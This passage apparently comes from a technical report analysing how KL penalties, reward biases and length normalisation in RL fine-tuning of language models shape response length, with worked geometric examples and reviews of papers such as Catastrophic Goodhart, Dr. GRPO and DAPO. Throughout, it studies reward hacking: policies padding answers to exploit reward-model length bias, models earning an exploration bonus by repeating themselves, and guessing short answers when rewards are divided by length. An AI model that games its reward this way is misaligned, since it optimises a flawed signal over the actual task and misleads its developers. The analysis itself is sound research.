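A 0/1 correctness reward can make the optimal policy's responses longer or shorter on average than the reference's. It lengthens them only where the reference's correct answers are longer on average than its wrong ones. Suppose the reference answers a question correctly 40% of the time, using 300 tokens on average when it is right and 500 when it is wrong, for a mean of 420. At $\beta=0.1$ the optimal policy is almost always right and averages 300 tokens (own calculation). Correct answers all earn the same reward, so the KL penalty keeps them in the same proportions as in the reference.

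A learned reward can make optimal responses longer even if it has no length bias on average, because the formula contains the exponential of the reward. Suppose a finished answer scores 1. The reference policy stops there half the time and otherwise adds a paragraph, which changes the score to 1.2 or 0.8 with equal probability. At $\beta=0.1$ the value of the state is 1.087, and the stop probability falls from 50% to 21% (own calculation). The optimal policy continues more often because it can make the paragraphs that raise the score more likely. Those paragraphs are worth having if the scores are accurate, but adding them is length exploitation if the variation in scores is only reward model error.

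### A worked example with a steady length bias

Suppose the reference policy stops with probability $h=0.005$ at every position, so that its responses average 200 tokens, and the reward rises by $a=0.0002$ per token whatever the text contains. (The example and its numbers are the report's own.) The reference probability of a length $L$ is $(1-h)^{L-1}h$, a geometric distribution. The optimal policy multiplies this by $e^{aL/\beta}$ and normalises. The result is again geometric, with continuation probability

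$$q=(1-h)\,e^{a/\beta}$$

and mean length $1/(1-q)$, as long as $q$ is below 1.

| β | Mean length (tokens) | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 250 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 332 | 0.15 |
| 0.06 | 596 | 0.89 |
| 0.05 | 988 | 2.35 |
| 0.04 | about 80,000 | about 393 |
| below about 0.0399 | no optimum | – |

(A nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithm is natural.)

The stop rule leads to the same result. At $\beta=0.05$, the return from stopping is 0.08 below the value of the current state at every position, because both include the reward already collected. The stop probability therefore falls by the same factor everywhere, from 0.5% to 0.1%.

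Halving $\beta$ from 0.2 to 0.1 adds about 80 tokens to the mean length, but going from 0.05 to 0.04 adds about 79,000. To a good approximation, the bias subtracts $a/\beta$ from the stop probability. At $\beta=0.2$ it subtracts 0.001 from 0.005, and at 0.04 it subtracts nearly all of the 0.005. The exact threshold is $a/(-\log(1-h))$, or about 0.0399. At or below it, $q$ is at least 1 and the weights no longer have a finite sum. Every policy then has an alternative with longer responses and a higher objective, so only the token limit bounds the length. With $\beta=0.03$ and a limit of 4,096 tokens, the mean length is about 3,650 and a quarter of responses hit the limit, assuming that cut-off text also receives $a$ per token. Under the reference policy, about one response in 800 million would reach the limit.

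The threshold is close to $a$ times the reference's mean length, or 0.04 here, so $\beta$ has to exceed roughly the reward that an average reference response earns from its length. The constant $c$ added to every step in the previous section has the same effect as $a$, so a KL penalty can contain the effect of a survival bonus if the bonus is small enough.

### What extra length costs in KL

The third column of the table shows why the penalty is such a weak brake. Going from 200 tokens to 988 costs 2.35 nats. If $m_0$ and $m$ are the old and new mean lengths, the cost is approximately

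$$\mathrm{KL}\approx\frac{m}{m_0}-1-\log\frac{m}{m_0}$$

This gives a KL divergence of 2.34 nats for the same change. The divergence is 0.005 nats when responses are 10% longer, 0.31 when they are twice as long and 6.7 when they are ten times as long. No policy can reach the same mean length with a smaller divergence, because the optimum changes only the stop probability and leaves the choice among the other tokens unchanged.

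The total divergence is small because the model changes very little at each position. Lowering the stop probability from 0.5% to 0.1% adds only 0.0024 nats per token. Making a single word certain where the reference gives it a probability of about 10% would use the same 2.35 nats. Best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, can diverge from the reference by a similar amount. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves under mild conditions that its divergence is at most $\log n-(n-1)/n$, or 2.37 nats for $n=28$. A developer who allows that much divergence therefore also allows answers five times as long.

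The KL formula also explains the threshold. Its slope is $1/m_0-1/m$, so one more token of mean length adds $\beta(1/m_0-1/m)$ to the KL penalty. This increase never exceeds $\beta/m_0$, however long the responses get. At $\beta=0.05$ that limit is 0.00025 per token, just above the 0.0002 that each token adds to the reward. At $\beta=0.04$ the two are equal to within rounding, and at lower $\beta$ each extra token adds more reward than penalty at any length.

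### Changing the assumptions

The example assumes that the length bias grows without limit. If it instead levels off at 1,000 tokens and never adds more than 0.2 points, there is an optimum for every positive $\beta$. At $\beta=0.04$ the mean length is then about 615 tokens instead of 80,000, and it rises to only about 1,200 as $\beta$ approaches zero (own calculation). Correctness rewards are bounded in this way, but reward models usually are not because, as Mroueh points out, their last layer can output any number. The experiments with learned rewards address how these scores actually vary with length.

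A constant stop probability is also unrealistic. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) gives the example of a JSON object (structured data in braces), where the model almost never stops between the opening and closing braces. Moving the stopping points to the ends of sentences makes little difference by itself. If the reference model writes sentences of 20 tokens and stops after each with probability 10%, the mean length is again 200 tokens, and the optimum at $\beta=0.05$ is about 800 instead of 988. The threshold moves only from 0.0399 to 0.038 (own calculation).

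A strong stopping signal at the end of the answer matters much more. For example, a reference model might reach a natural ending after 200 tokens, stop there 95% of the time, and otherwise write another 100 tokens before it can stop again with the same probability. With the same bias and $\beta=0.05$, the mean length rises from 205 tokens to 208, and the threshold for $\beta$ falls to about 0.007 (own calculation). So two reference models with nearly the same average length can differ greatly in how easily a biased reward lengthens their answers.

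An optimum exists under a linear bias only if the reference's probability of very long responses falls fast enough to offset $e^{aL/\beta}$. A normal distribution falls faster than any exponential, so an optimum exists for every positive $\beta$. If lengths were normal with mean 200 and standard deviation 50, the optimum would shift the mean by $a\sigma^2/\beta$, to 210 tokens at $\beta=0.05$ and 250 at $\beta=0.01$ (own calculation). Mroueh gives a matching general bound on the reward gain. For rewards with tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the bound grows with the square root of the KL divergence. For somewhat heavier tails, including the geometric case, it has an additional term that is linear in the KL divergence.

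Measured lengths don't settle which case is realistic. *Scheduling LLM Inference* tested 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations, with 100 responses each. An exponential distribution, the continuous version of the geometric, passed a standard test of fit for only 10.7% of the prompts, while the heavier-tailed log-t distribution passed for 93.1%. On average, the 99th percentile was 10.8 times the median, compared with 6.6 times for a geometric distribution (own calculation). The paper also proves that the tail follows a power law if enough generations have stop rates close to zero. Under a power law, a linear length bias would have no optimum at any $\beta$. However, 100 responses per prompt provide little information about lengths that occur once in a million responses.

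In *Robust Length Prediction*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) sampled two models repeatedly on mathematics, coding, long-text and chat prompts. Responses typically differed from the median length for their prompt by 12% to 18%, much less than the 100% a geometric distribution would give (own calculation). They still call the distributions heavy-tailed because the longest response to some prompts was two to four times the median, though a geometric distribution would give a ratio of nearly five with 16 samples. In *CASTILLO* (2025), a dataset of response lengths, standard deviations likewise range from a few dozen tokens to a couple of hundred, depending on the model and task.

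I would not take the narrow spread as reassurance, because the rare long responses decide whether there is an optimum.

Suppose 999 responses in 1,000 have exactly 200 tokens and the remaining one is a rambling response whose length is geometrically distributed with a mean of 2,000 tokens. The overall mean is only 202 tokens, but the threshold for $\beta$ rises tenfold, to about 0.4. At $\beta=0.05$ and with a limit of 4,096 tokens, 99.9% of the optimal policy's responses are of the rambling kind (own calculation, again assuming that cut-off text receives a reward of $a$ per token).

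### Heavy-tailed rewards and Catastrophic Goodhart

The best-known negative result about KL penalties concerns rewards with heavier tails than these. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, split the reward into true utility and an error. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential in $t$. If rewards under the reference policy are heavy-tailed, some policies have arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. If the error causes the heavy tail and true utility is light-tailed, these policies are barely more useful than the reference, because such a small divergence can hardly change average utility.

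The proof raises the total probability of all responses that score above a high level $t$ to $c/t$, without changing their relative proportions. This adds at least about $c$ to the average reward. The KL divergence is at most about $(c/t)\log(1/\bar F(t))$, where $\bar F(t)$ is the reference probability of scoring above $t$. For a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the divergence goes to zero as $t$ increases. The argument also applies to language models because their transitions are deterministic and the reward depends only on the final text.

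Length could produce a heavy-tailed reward. Suppose the reward is linear in length and the reference exceeds $n$ tokens with probability $(100/n)^2$ for $n$ above 100, which again gives a mean of 200. Raising the share of responses beyond 100,000 tokens from one in a million to one in a thousand doubles the mean length at a KL divergence of 0.006 nats from the reference, compared with 0.31 in the geometric example (own calculation). The median barely changes, so a developer who looked at typical answers would see nothing wrong. A token limit rules out the extreme cases. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that no reward is strictly heavy-tailed when the context is finite, but argue that a reward can be effectively heavy-tailed if it takes large enough values.

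The geometric example is light-tailed as Kwa and colleagues define it, and they prove that for light tails a bounded KL divergence means a bounded average reward. A cap of 2.35 nats would therefore hold the mean length to 988 tokens, however large the bias. The example fails under a fixed weight $\beta$, which guarantees no such limit once the bias exceeds the threshold. Developers sometimes adjust $\beta$ during training to keep the divergence near a target, which acts more like a cap. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if error and utility are independent and light-tailed, and utility is unbounded, then utility grows without limit as $\beta$ approaches zero. They doubt the independence assumption. The theorem also presupposes an optimum at every small $\beta$, which the geometric example lacks (own observation).

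When they examined two open reward models, the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The reference policy would almost never write the best one, so using it 1% of the time would have added 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by about 0.02 points. But the random sequences all had 1,024 tokens and the generated ones at most 133, so these tests provide little evidence about how the reward behaves as responses grow (own observation). Lengthening responses also requires much less KL divergence than producing a strange string of tokens. In the geometric example, 13.35 nats would be enough to make responses 17 times as long.

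Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose replacing the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, which penalises large probability ratios more heavily. The optimum then weights responses by a power of the reward above some cutoff instead of by an exponential of the reward. For a broad class of heavy tails, this keeps the average reward finite at any fixed limit on the divergence. They used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on deliberately heavy-tailed rewards. The score from a stronger reward model not used in training rose and then collapsed under the KL penalty, but mostly rose and levelled off under Rényi penalties.

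This remedy does not remove the threshold in the geometric example. A policy that samples from the reference distribution restricted to responses longer than $\tau$ tokens has a mean length of about $\tau+200$, and its KL divergence and every Rényi divergence from the reference are about $\tau/200$. With a fixed $\beta$ below 0.0399, increasing $\tau$ therefore raises the penalised reward without limit (own derivation). A chi-squared penalty would remove the threshold because it grows exponentially with $\tau$ for this policy.

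### What a larger β can do

A larger $\beta$ reduces the effect of a length bias and can restore an optimum where there was none. In the geometric example, keeping the mean length to 220 tokens takes a $\beta$ of about 0.44. But the penalty divides all reward differences by the same number, including differences in quality. An answer that scores one point higher has its odds multiplied by about 485 million at $\beta=0.05$, but only by about 10 at $\beta=0.44$ (own calculation). Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove the general version for flawed rewards. A larger penalty weight lowers their bound on the loss from reward errors, but it also limits how far training can move from the reference to make real improvements.

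Changing $\beta$ does not change how much length counts relative to quality in the reward. With a bias of 0.0002 per token, 5,000 tokens of padding raise the reward as much as one point of quality, so a response with the extra padding and one with the extra quality get the same log-ratio as each other at any $\beta$. Only changing the reward can alter this. A larger $\beta$ also does not correct a reference policy that is already too wordy, because it only pulls the trained model back towards that policy.

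Actual training may also end up far from this optimum. In experiments on summarisation and safety, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that best-of-$n$ sampling came close to the highest reward possible for a given divergence, while PPO and GRPO fell well short of it. This may be partly because several common implementations of the KL term, as Tang and Munos show, do not follow the gradient of the objective analysed here.

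## Theory: why implemented KL terms can act differently on length

The part of the KL gradient that many implementations omit acts on the decision to stop.

### A sum with a random number of terms

Write $\ell_t$ for the log-ratio at token $t$ and $K(s_t)$ for the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions in state $s_t$. Given $s_t$, the average of $\ell_t$ over the policy's own choice of token is $K(s_t)$. Adding up over a response gives the chain rule

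$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}K(s_t)\Big]$$

where $T$, the number of tokens, is random. The sum includes the position of the EOS token, as *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) spells out. This matters in practice. In the geometric example with a mean length of 988 tokens, the tokens before the end contribute 3.95 nats on average, and the EOS token contributes −1.60, for a total of 2.35 (own calculation). Code that left out the EOS token would charge 68% too much for the same length. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* accordingly asks implementers to count termination consistently and to exclude padding.

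$K(s_t)$ is never negative, so for a given policy an extra position never lowers the expected penalty. Ye, Pham and colleagues (2025) conclude in *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* that a KL penalty inside the reward lowers the reward of longer responses and could keep a model from learning to reason at length. To offset this, they added an "exploration reward" of $-C/|y|$, which rises towards zero as the response gets longer. They gave it a weight of 0.2 and correctness a weight of 0.8.

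With this bonus, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote longer answers during training on MATH, whereas the correctness reward alone did not lengthen them. Without the bonus, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct still wrote longer mathematics answers, but not longer code. These comparisons varied the bonus but not $\beta$, so they do not show that the KL penalty had kept answers short. The models often earned the bonus by repeating themselves.

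The bonus can offset the penalty only up to a point, because the bonus levels off while the penalty keeps growing with length. With $C=100$, $\beta=0.01$ and a divergence of 0.05 nats per token, each additional token adds more bonus than penalty only until the response reaches 200 tokens (own calculation).

### The charge for continuing

To see how the penalty reaches the stop decision, differentiate it. The policy appears twice in $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\sum_k\ell_k]$, in the sampling and in the log-ratios. The gradient of the log-ratios is $\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)$, which averages to zero because probabilities always sum to 1. What remains is

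$$\nabla\mathrm{KL}=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid s_t)\sum_{k=1}^{T}\ell_k\Big]$$

Token $y_t$ cannot affect the log-ratios before it, so those terms also average to zero. Tang and Munos split the rest into a local part and a part for later tokens:

$$\nabla\mathrm{KL}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \ell_t\,\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid s_t)\Big]}_{\text{local}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\Big(\sum_{k>t}\ell_k\Big)\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid s_t)\Big]}_{\text{later tokens}}$$

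The local part is the sum of the gradients of $K(s_t)$, with the states treated as given. In the later-token part, the inner sum equals, on average, the KL divergence that accumulates after $y_t$. This is zero after the EOS token and zero or more after any other token. The later-token part therefore penalizes continuing for all the divergence that follows.

A token-level KL loss computes a KL term at each sampled position and sums the gradients, which gives at best the local part. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) describes the same contrast. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) proves a similar split for a method whose own penalty also omits the later-token part.

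Suppose a response has reached a natural ending, where the trained model and the reference both stop with probability 50%. If the trained model continues, it writes 100 more tokens that each diverge from the reference by 0.05 nats. Continuing therefore adds 5 nats of KL divergence, which lowers the reward by 0.5 points at $\beta=0.1$. The local part is zero at this ending because the two models agree there, so a token-level loss does not push the model toward stopping.

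Suppose instead that the extra tokens raise the expected reward by 0.3, which is less than the KL penalty they add. If the later text stays fixed, training on the full gradient leads the model to continue 12% of the time, while training on only the local part of the gradient leads it to continue 95% of the time (own calculation). The token-level loss does not reward length here, but it leaves out a KL penalty that the objective contains.

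### KL in the reward and KL in the loss

When the KL penalty is part of the reward, as in PPO, penalties on later tokens affect the advantages of earlier tokens, just as any later reward does. The penalty can therefore supply the later-token part.

The advantage estimate determines how much of the KL penalty on later tokens counts toward the decision to continue. Ye and colleagues used a common PPO setting in which the direct weight of later rewards shrinks by 5% per token, and the value network must account for the remainder. If that network predicted the same value everywhere, the advantage of continuing would include only 0.94 of the 5 nats in the example (own calculation).

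For a penalty in the loss, as in GRPO, the choice of estimator matters as well. Code usually estimates $K(s_t)$ from the one token that it sampled, in one of three ways:

- K1 is the log-ratio itself, $\ell_t$.
- K2 is $\tfrac12\ell_t^2$.
- K3 is $u-\log u-1$ with $u=e^{-\ell_t}$, the form that GRPO uses.

K1 and K3 estimate the KL divergence correctly on average, but differentiating them does not give the correct gradient on average. Automatic differentiation treats the sampled token as fixed, so it omits the policy's effect on which tokens are sampled. For K1, the only remaining term is $\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid s_t)$, which averages to zero.

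In the example of the ending after "Paris.", training had raised the stop probability from 0.5 to 0.7. With K1 in the loss, the gradient on the raw score of the EOS token is 0.3 when the model stops and −0.7 when it continues. Weighted by the probabilities of stopping and continuing, 0.7 and 0.3, these gradients average to zero. Neither gradient depends on the reference probability of 0.5, so K1 in the loss adds noise but does not penalize the model for moving away from the reference.

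K2 has the wrong average value but yields the correct local gradient, which is 0.18 in this example. K3 yields the gradient of the KL divergence with the two models swapped, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi)$, at states that the trained model visits, which is 0.20 here. The two gradients are close because the models are still similar, and they separate as the models move apart.

The geometric example, with its reference stop probability $h=0.005$ and length bias $a=0.0002$ per token, shows what this can do to length. If the trained model stops with probability $p$, continuing brings $a/p$ in extra reward on average. With K2 in the loss, training comes to rest where

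$$\beta\log\frac hp\approx\frac ap$$

With K3, $p$ settles where $\beta(h-p)\approx a$, or $p\approx h-a/\beta$. The table gives the resulting mean lengths in tokens, which I calculated using exact average gradients and no division by length.

| KL term | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | Resting point exists for β above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full gradient | 250 | 332 | 988 | 0.040 |
| K2 in the loss | 259 | none | none | 0.108 |
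| K3 in the loss | 250 | 333 | 996 | 0.040 |
| K1 in the loss | none | none | none | never |

"None" means that the stop probability keeps falling until only the token limit ends responses. At $\beta=0.1$ the true objective has an optimum at 332 tokens, but training with the correct local gradient would increase length past that point and keep increasing it. Omitting the later-token part raises the $\beta$ needed to contain the bias by a factor of about 2.7.

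K3 also omits the later-token part, but it resists a falling stop probability more strongly than K2. This makes up for the omission in this example only because all the divergence is in the stop decision. In the example with 100 further tokens, where the divergence is in the later text, the model would settle at continuing 86% of the time under K3, much closer to the 95% under K2 than to the 12% under the full gradient. K3's resistance also comes almost entirely from sampled EOS tokens, so a batch in which every response hits the token limit provides hardly any.

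### Experiments on KL placement

Neither of the two main experimental comparisons reports response lengths. They show that these gradient errors affect training, but not how they affect length.

Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on MATH with a correctness reward. With K1 in the loss, the model had the highest KL divergence from the reference at a given reward, whatever the value of $\beta$, as expected of a penalty that has no effect. K3 in the loss and a correct gradient gave similar results at $\beta=0.001$. They suggest that the model stayed so close to the reference that swapping the two models in the KL divergence made little difference.

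They then studied a case with a large divergence, training the 8B model to imitate a 70B model by minimising the KL divergence from it. Using K3 as a token-level loss made little progress. A correct token-level gradient reduced the divergence, and adding the later-token part reduced it faster, especially with methods that lower the noise. Because the divergence is summed over tokens, this last gain could have come from shorter answers as well as better imitation, and the two can't be distinguished without the answer lengths (own observation).

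In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested K1 and K3 in the reward and, separately, in the loss. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH with four values of $\beta$ from 0.05 to 1 and a limit of 1,024 tokens.

- K1 in the reward, the only one of the four with the correct full gradient, trained stably.
- K3 in the loss also trained stably, but the resulting models did worse. At $\beta=0.05$, K1 in the reward gave Qwen a relative advantage of about 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside the training subject. For Llama the figures were 16% and 4%.
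- K1 in the loss made training unstable at several values of $\beta$, probably because of the noise it adds.
- K3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every $\beta$.

The "Paris." example makes the collapse less surprising. The K3 penalty in that example is 0.05 for stopping and 0.16 for continuing, although the trained model already stops more often than the reference (own calculation). Using K3 in the reward therefore pushes the stop probability even further above the reference's. Adding K3 to both the reward and the loss restores the correct gradient, and in Shah and colleagues' test this also performed better than using K3 in the loss alone.

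Zhang and Ba recommend the opposite. They argue that when reasoning is long and the reward is reliable, penalizing each token for all later divergence does not help, and that the KL term should be applied in the loss, token by token. In their tests on questions that require a search engine, GRPO averaged 31.2% accuracy, while WARP, a method with a sequence-level KL penalty, averaged 10.6%. But WARP is a different training method, built around averaging model weights, so the gap cannot be attributed to the KL term alone.

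Response length might explain why the two results differ, since the later-token penalty grows with the amount of text still to come and Shah and colleagues' main runs allowed only 1,024 tokens. None of these experiments tested this by varying the KL term and the length limit together.

*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports that GRPO typically produced shorter responses than DAPO, especially with a small KL weight. The comparison also changed how the loss averages over tokens, so it does not isolate the effect of the KL penalty.

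### When the estimated penalty turns negative

The KL divergence is never negative, but a sampled log-ratio often is. If the model continues after "Paris.", the log-ratio is $\log(0.3/0.5)$, or −0.51, and with $\beta=0.1$ the KL term adds 0.051 to the reward. If the model stops, the log-ratio is +0.34, and the KL term subtracts 0.034. This difference pulls the stop probability back towards the reference. The average log-ratio, weighted by the model's probabilities for the two choices, is the KL divergence, +0.08.

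That average is guaranteed to be non-negative only if the software samples from the same probabilities it uses to compute the log-ratios. Generation settings can break this condition. The *Training FAQ*, an undated page in the documentation for Hugging Face's widely used training library TRL, warns of two such settings.

A minimum length, for example, makes the sampler ignore the EOS token until the response has reached a set number of tokens. Suppose that before that point the reference gives the EOS token a probability of 1% and the trained model gives it 90%, with the other tokens in the same proportions in both models. The sampler can only pick other tokens, and each has a log-ratio of $\log(0.10/0.99)$, or −2.29. At $\beta=0.1$, the KL term adds 0.23 to the reward per token, or 6.9 over a minimum of 30 tokens (own calculation). The FAQ describes the reverse case, in which the model gives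 the EOS token a very low probability, but that would make the other tokens' log-ratios positive on average.

The other setting is top-k sampling, which draws only from the $k$ most probable tokens. A model can spread most of its probability over the rest of the vocabulary, so that the sampled tokens have low probabilities. For example, suppose $k=2$ and the top two tokens have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3 under the reference model but 0.1 each under the trained model. The average log-ratio is then −1.35, so the KL term adds 0.135 per token to the reward at $\beta=0.1$ (own calculation).

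With a minimum length, the KL term rewards a fixed number of tokens, and a model that has learned to favour the EOS token may stop as soon as the sampler allows it. With top-k sampling, the reward continues for as long as the response does. A hundred extra tokens would add 13.5 points, far more than the reward for a correct answer, so the KL penalty would act as a survival bonus.

These figures compare returns and do not show that training would find such policies. Hugging Face says that exploiting the error can be much easier than learning the intended reward, but gives no measurements. It recommends sampling from the model's full distribution with no minimum length. Hugging Face's more recent page, *PPO Trainer*, still describes summing the KL term over tokens and subtracting it from the score, so the sampling settings still matter there. The page also recommends a fixed deduction for responses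 that lack an EOS token. This reduces the gain from never stopping, but it would cancel a gain of 13.5 points only if the deduction were at least that large.

K3 is never negative, so it cannot reward the model in this way. In the minimum-length example, it would give a penalty of 6.6 per token instead of a reward of 2.29, before multiplying by $\beta$ (own calculation).

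## Theory: what dividing by length changes

Developers often try to limit unwanted growth in response length by dividing a quantity by the number of tokens. This quantity can be the reward, the policy loss, the log-probabilities in a preference loss, or the probability ratio that corrects for reusing old responses. Each choice has a different effect on when the model stops.

### Dividing the reward

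Suppose a reward model's score is $r=q+a|y|$, where $q$ is quality and $a$ is a length bias per token. Dividing by length gives

$$\frac{r}{|y|}=\frac{q}{|y|}+a$$

The bias is now a constant and no longer favours longer answers. But the division also applies to quality. Two answers of quality 2 with 100 and 200 tokens earn 0.02 and 0.01, each plus $a$, so the shorter one earns more. If every score is 3 lower, they earn −0.01 and −0.005, each plus $a$, and the longer one earns more. The reward model's arbitrary zero point therefore determines whether training favours short or long answers, as it does with discounting.

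GRPO's group mean does not remove this dependence. A constant $k$ added to every score becomes $k/|y|$ after the division, which varies with response length. Ye and colleagues used a term of this kind, $-C/|y|$, as an exploration reward to make answers longer.

Dividing a 0/1 correctness reward by response length changes the task, even though the reward has a natural zero. A policy that is right 90% of the time in 1,000 tokens gets an average reward of 0.0009. A policy that guesses in 10 tokens and is right 5% of the time gets 0.005, so guessing scores higher (own calculation).

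### Subtracting a charge per token

The alternative is to subtract a length penalty $\alpha|y|$, which leaves $q+(a-\alpha)|y|$. Adding a constant to every score then shifts every result equally, so the zero point does not matter. However, the developer needs to know $a$ to set the penalty correctly. In the geometric example, with $a=0.0002$, $\beta=0.05$ and a reference mean of 200 tokens, the optimal mean length is 988 tokens without a penalty, 332 with $\alpha=0.0001$, 200 with $\alpha=0.0002$ and 143 with $\alpha=0.0003$ (own calculation). Even a penalty half the size of the bias removes most of the excess length, while one larger than the bias makes answers shorter than the reference's. A constant penalty per token can also cancel only a linear bias. If the bias levels off at 1,000 tokens, a penalty that cancels it up to that point penalises every token beyond it.

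A correctness reward has no bias for a length penalty to cancel, so the penalty only trades accuracy for shorter answers. In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) argue against per-token penalties because the model may end its answer early to reduce the penalty instead of solving the problem, and because problems need such different lengths that no single value of $\alpha$ suits them all. The soft punishment in *DAPO* is also additive, but it doesn't affect most answers because it starts only near the token limit.

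GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which magnifies the effect of a tiny length penalty as well as that of a tiny discount. With a discount this happens when every answer in a group is correct, but with a length penalty it also happens when every answer is wrong. The model would therefore learn to end its attempts early on problems it cannot yet solve (own observation).

### Dividing the policy loss

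The policy gradient, which Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, derive step by step, is

$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}\Big[(R-b)\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

where $b$ is a baseline. The sum over tokens appears because the log of a product is a sum, and nothing in the derivation divides it by length. The baseline reduces noise without changing the average gradient, because the average of $\nabla\log\pi$ is zero.

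GRPO's loss divides each response's sum by $|y|$. Ignoring clipping and the division by the standard deviation, the update becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{R-b}{|y|}\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\Big]$$

With $b$ held fixed, this is the gradient of $\mathbb{E}[(R-b)/|y|]$ (own derivation). Dividing the loss by length is therefore equivalent to subtracting the baseline from the reward and dividing the result by length. Correct answers score above the baseline, so they gain more when they are short, while wrong answers score below it and lose less when they are long. The baseline now also affects the expected gradient, because the average of $\nabla\log\pi/|y|$ is generally not zero.

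Liu and colleagues reach the same conclusion by looking at the weight of each token. In a group with one correct answer out of four, each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. If one wrong answer has 100 tokens and another has 1,000, dividing by length gives their tokens weights of −0.0058 and −0.00058. Training therefore pushes down the probability of each token in the short answer ten times as hard, including the EOS token that ended it. Among correct answers, tokens in shorter answers get a larger boost.

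Liu and colleagues audited TRL, OpenRLHF, verl, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero. They suspect that the practice of dividing by response length came from pretraining code. There, developers pack text into contexts of a fixed length, so averaging over the tokens divides by a constant. In reinforcement learning, responses vary in length, so the same line of code gives a token a different weight depending on the length of its response. Their corrected algorithm, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant such as the token limit, and also drops the division by the group's standard deviation.

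The audit may overstate how many codebases have this particular bias. *Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes verl's default as averaging over all tokens in a group. This gives every token the same weight and affects length differently from averaging within each response. Either verl changed its default after the audit, or the audit marked any division by an actual token count as biased.

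### How mean length drifts

Even if wrong answers get longer and correct ones shorter, the average could move either way. An idealised calculation (the report's own) gives the direction. Suppose that the policy can set the probability of every response separately and that training follows the natural gradient, an update that measures steps by how much they change the policy's probabilities. If a response has weight $w(y)$ in the update, its log-probability then changes at the rate $w(y)-\mathbb{E}[w]$. Mean length $L$ changes at the rate

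$$\frac{dL}{d\tau}=\sum_y |y|\,\pi(y\mid x)\big(w(y)-\mathbb{E}[w]\big)=\mathrm{Cov}(w,|y|)$$

where $\tau$ is training time. Let the baseline be the average reward. Without division $w=R-b$, and with it $w=(R-b)/|y|$, so the two drifts are

$$\text{undivided: }\ \mathrm{Cov}(R,|y|)\qquad\qquad \text{divided: }\ -L\,\mathrm{Cov}\Big(R,\frac{1}{|y|}\Big)$$

The second follows because $\mathbb{E}[w|y|]=\mathbb{E}[R-b]=0$, which leaves $-L\,\mathbb{E}[w]$. Undivided weights are larger by a factor of about $L$, so the table shows their drift divided by $L$ to make the two drifts comparable.

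| Reward and lengths for one prompt | Undivided, rescaled by 1/L | Divided by each response's length |
|---|---|---|
| Reward $a\lvert y\rvert$; 100 or 300 tokens, equally likely | +50a | +66.7a |
| 0/1 reward, independent of length | 0 | 0 |
| 40% correct; correct answers 300 tokens, wrong ones 500 | −0.11 | −0.13 |
| 50% correct; correct answers 400 tokens, wrong ones 100 or 1,000 | −0.08 | +0.36 |
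| 50% correct; correct answers 100 or 1,000 tokens, wrong ones 400 | +0.08 | −0.36 |

Dividing by length does not remove the exploit when the reward rises with length. It changes how much each response counts, but longer responses still have the higher reward, so length still grows, and slightly faster than it does without the division.

If the reward is independent of length, mean length does not drift under either rule, but the lengths of correct and wrong answers can still change. With lengths of 100 and 300 tokens and 25% accuracy, dividing by length shortens correct answers at a rate of 0.25 and lengthens wrong ones at a rate of 0.083. There are three times as many wrong answers, so the two changes cancel in the average. Liu and colleagues are therefore right about each group, but their argument does not by itself imply that answers get longer overall.

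For mean length to rise, a further condition is needed, such as wrong answers varying much more in length than correct ones. In the case with wrong answers of 100 or 1,000 tokens, correct answers are shorter on average, and the undivided gradient makes answers shorter. Dividing by length makes mean length rise instead, because it penalises the short wrong answers much more heavily than the long ones. If the correct answers are the ones that vary widely in length, dividing rewards the short correct answers so strongly that mean length falls even though correct answers are longer on average, and the model could lose long reasoning that works.

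Which case applies depends on the responses to a single prompt, which published averages seldom show. Fatemi and colleagues report that R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, averaged 3,518 tokens on MATH500 when it was right and 11,519 when it was wrong. But these averages combine different problems. Harder problems probably lead to both longer answers and more wrong ones, so the gap could arise even if length and correctness were unrelated within each problem.

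The calculation also simplifies the policy by ignoring that responses share parameters in a real network, where a change at one possible ending affects the others. The drifts describe only the immediate direction of change from the current policy, not where training ends up.

### Averaging over all tokens

*DAPO* replaces the average within each response with an average over all tokens in the group:

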